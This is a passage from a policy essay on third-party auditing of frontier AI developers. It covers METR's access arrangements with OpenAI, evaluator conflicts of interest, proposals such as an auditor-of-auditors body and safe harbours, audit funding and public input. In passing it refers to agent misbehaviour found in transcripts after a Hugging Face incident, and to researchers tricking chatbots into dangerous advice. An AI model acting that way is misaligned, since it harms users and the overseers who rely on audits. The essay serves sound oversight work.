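I think the invitation matters more than the free credits, though the credits look bad. METR could in principle raise $400,000 elsewhere, but only OpenAI could let METR into its offices. The credits had one awkward consequence. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, and Stan points out that it used a model from the same family as some of the attackers.

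A LessWrong reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets. The Board, which investigated the Waymo school bus case, doesn't need a company's invitation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants more thorough inquiries, which could take weeks or months, to find out whether training caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work.

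Individual evaluators can have conflicts of interest even when their employers don't. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, checks employment but misses past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman adds that the forum's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. In one hypothetical example, a developer offers an evaluator a job at four times the salary during the evaluation.

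Such moves are common. The Carnegie report about California discloses that one of its writers has since gone to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. This doesn't show that either of them slanted their work, and the loopholes Bak-Coleman describes don't show that any evaluator has used them. METR depends on access to Anthropic but still said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. But a reader can't tell from a mild report whether the auditor found few problems or held back, and good rules would make it easier to tell.

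### Proposed remedies

Brundage and colleagues propose some simple remedies, such as having auditors disclose their financial relationships and setting a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for the auditor with the easiest terms.

They also propose an accreditation programme with several grades and specialities, since an expert on computer security may know little about how models behave. Accreditation would help a small customer who can't judge an auditor's skill. But auditing firms can end up earning it once and keeping it, so somebody has to check their work afterwards.

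For that, they suggest an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals in the early 2000s to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could revoke auditors' accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. A second review can find many problems, as it did when New York State's Comptroller rechecked the hiring audits that the city had reviewed.

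Safe harbours would protect people who test AI in good faith. A researcher who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice to report the flaw may be breaking the company's terms of use, and could lose their account or be sued. Brundage and colleagues would protect only those who follow established good practice, so that careless testers remain liable for harm. Employees need protection too. The engrossed Illinois text protects safety staff who report dangers to state or federal officials or to certain colleagues, but doesn't list the auditor among the protected recipients. Adding the auditor would have no drawback and might make staff more candid in interviews.

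Paying for audits is the hardest part. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the present arrangements unsustainable, and Brundage and colleagues say that alternatives to payment by the audited company need urgent study. Illinois already charges large developers a proportional share of the cost of running the law. A legislature could raise that fee, pay auditors from it and let the state assign them. The auditor in the example above would then lose no money by writing a harsh report.

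Insurers could also help, because an insurer that will have to pay for an accident needs to know the real risk and so has reason to prefer a strict auditor. But many policies don't make clear whether they cover harm from AI, so Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude such harm.

### Objections to audits

In Illinois, "independently audited" will mean that a company substantially followed rules that it largely wrote itself, but many people will read it as "safe". That misunderstanding could do harm if it led a hospital to buy a system. An audit report could reduce the danger by stating on its first page its scope, its assurance level and the date or event that ends its validity. Advertising rules may matter more, because few people read the first page of a report. A regulator could forbid companies to mention an audit without saying what the auditor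 checked.

The measurements may also be poor, even if the auditor is honest. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is hard to build an evaluation that reliably measures what it is supposed to measure, or to predict how people will use a system. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point, since an auditor with full access still gets a bad result from a bad test. These problems are a good reason to draw modest conclusions from audits, but a weaker reason to oppose them, because a company's private tests have the same faults and nobody outside can find them.

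An audit would cost the largest companies little relative to their revenue. METR's $400,000 in credits would be 0.08% of the revenue of a company at the Illinois threshold, and an audit that cost ten times as much would be 0.8%. Desai worries that smaller developers might be unable to afford assurance. Illinois exempts them from the audit, so it would not check a small company that had a dangerous model.

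There may not be enough auditors. Latham & Watkins expect a small pool at first, because traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described AI assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations combine their experts in consortia. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers try a practice audit before the law requires one, which would also train auditors. Waiting periods shrink the pool further, since many people who understand frontier models have recently worked for a company that builds them. The White House deadline, four weeks after the announcement, leaves little time to train auditors.

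Developers should also keep some secrets. A detailed account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers, and details of a training method would help rivals. Financial auditors and security testers already handle such material under strict contracts, so the need for secrecy justifies controlling auditors' access, not refusing it. Deciding what to publish is harder, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment showed. A reasonable rule would let the company remove evidence from the published report but never the auditor's conclusion, and would let a regulator read the whole report, whereas Illinois sends its officials the redacted copy.

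### What users and affected communities can do

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of assessment could miss the most important ways risks arise, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law as an example of a law too narrow in scope to change much.

By that standard, the Illinois law covers some rare disasters well but everyday harm poorly. Parents who want to know whether ChatGPT's crisis alerts work will learn nothing from an Illinois audit unless OpenAI happens to include the alerts in its framework. Brundage and colleagues would have audits cover self-harm and addiction, which is one of the best features of their proposal.

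None of the three schemes is known to let users or affected communities help choose the auditor or the questions. In Illinois, the public can read the redacted report and notify the state of a serious incident. But under the engrossed text, officials "shall" review incident reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public. Developers must give people a way to contact them but don't have to answer. Only the attorney general can sue under the act.

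Under the accord, the companies' own boards review compliance. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Giving one seat to someone who represents patients, parents or workers would be a first step, though the other nine members could easily outvote that person every time.

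A simpler reform would let protection bodies choose some of the claims the auditor checks. Each year a consumer group, a school district or a council like Amsterdam's could submit a few questions, such as "What share of crisis alerts reached a parent within an hour?" The auditor would have to answer each one in the published report or explain why the company's records were insufficient, for example because the company had never measured the delay. The groups would not need access to any company secrets.
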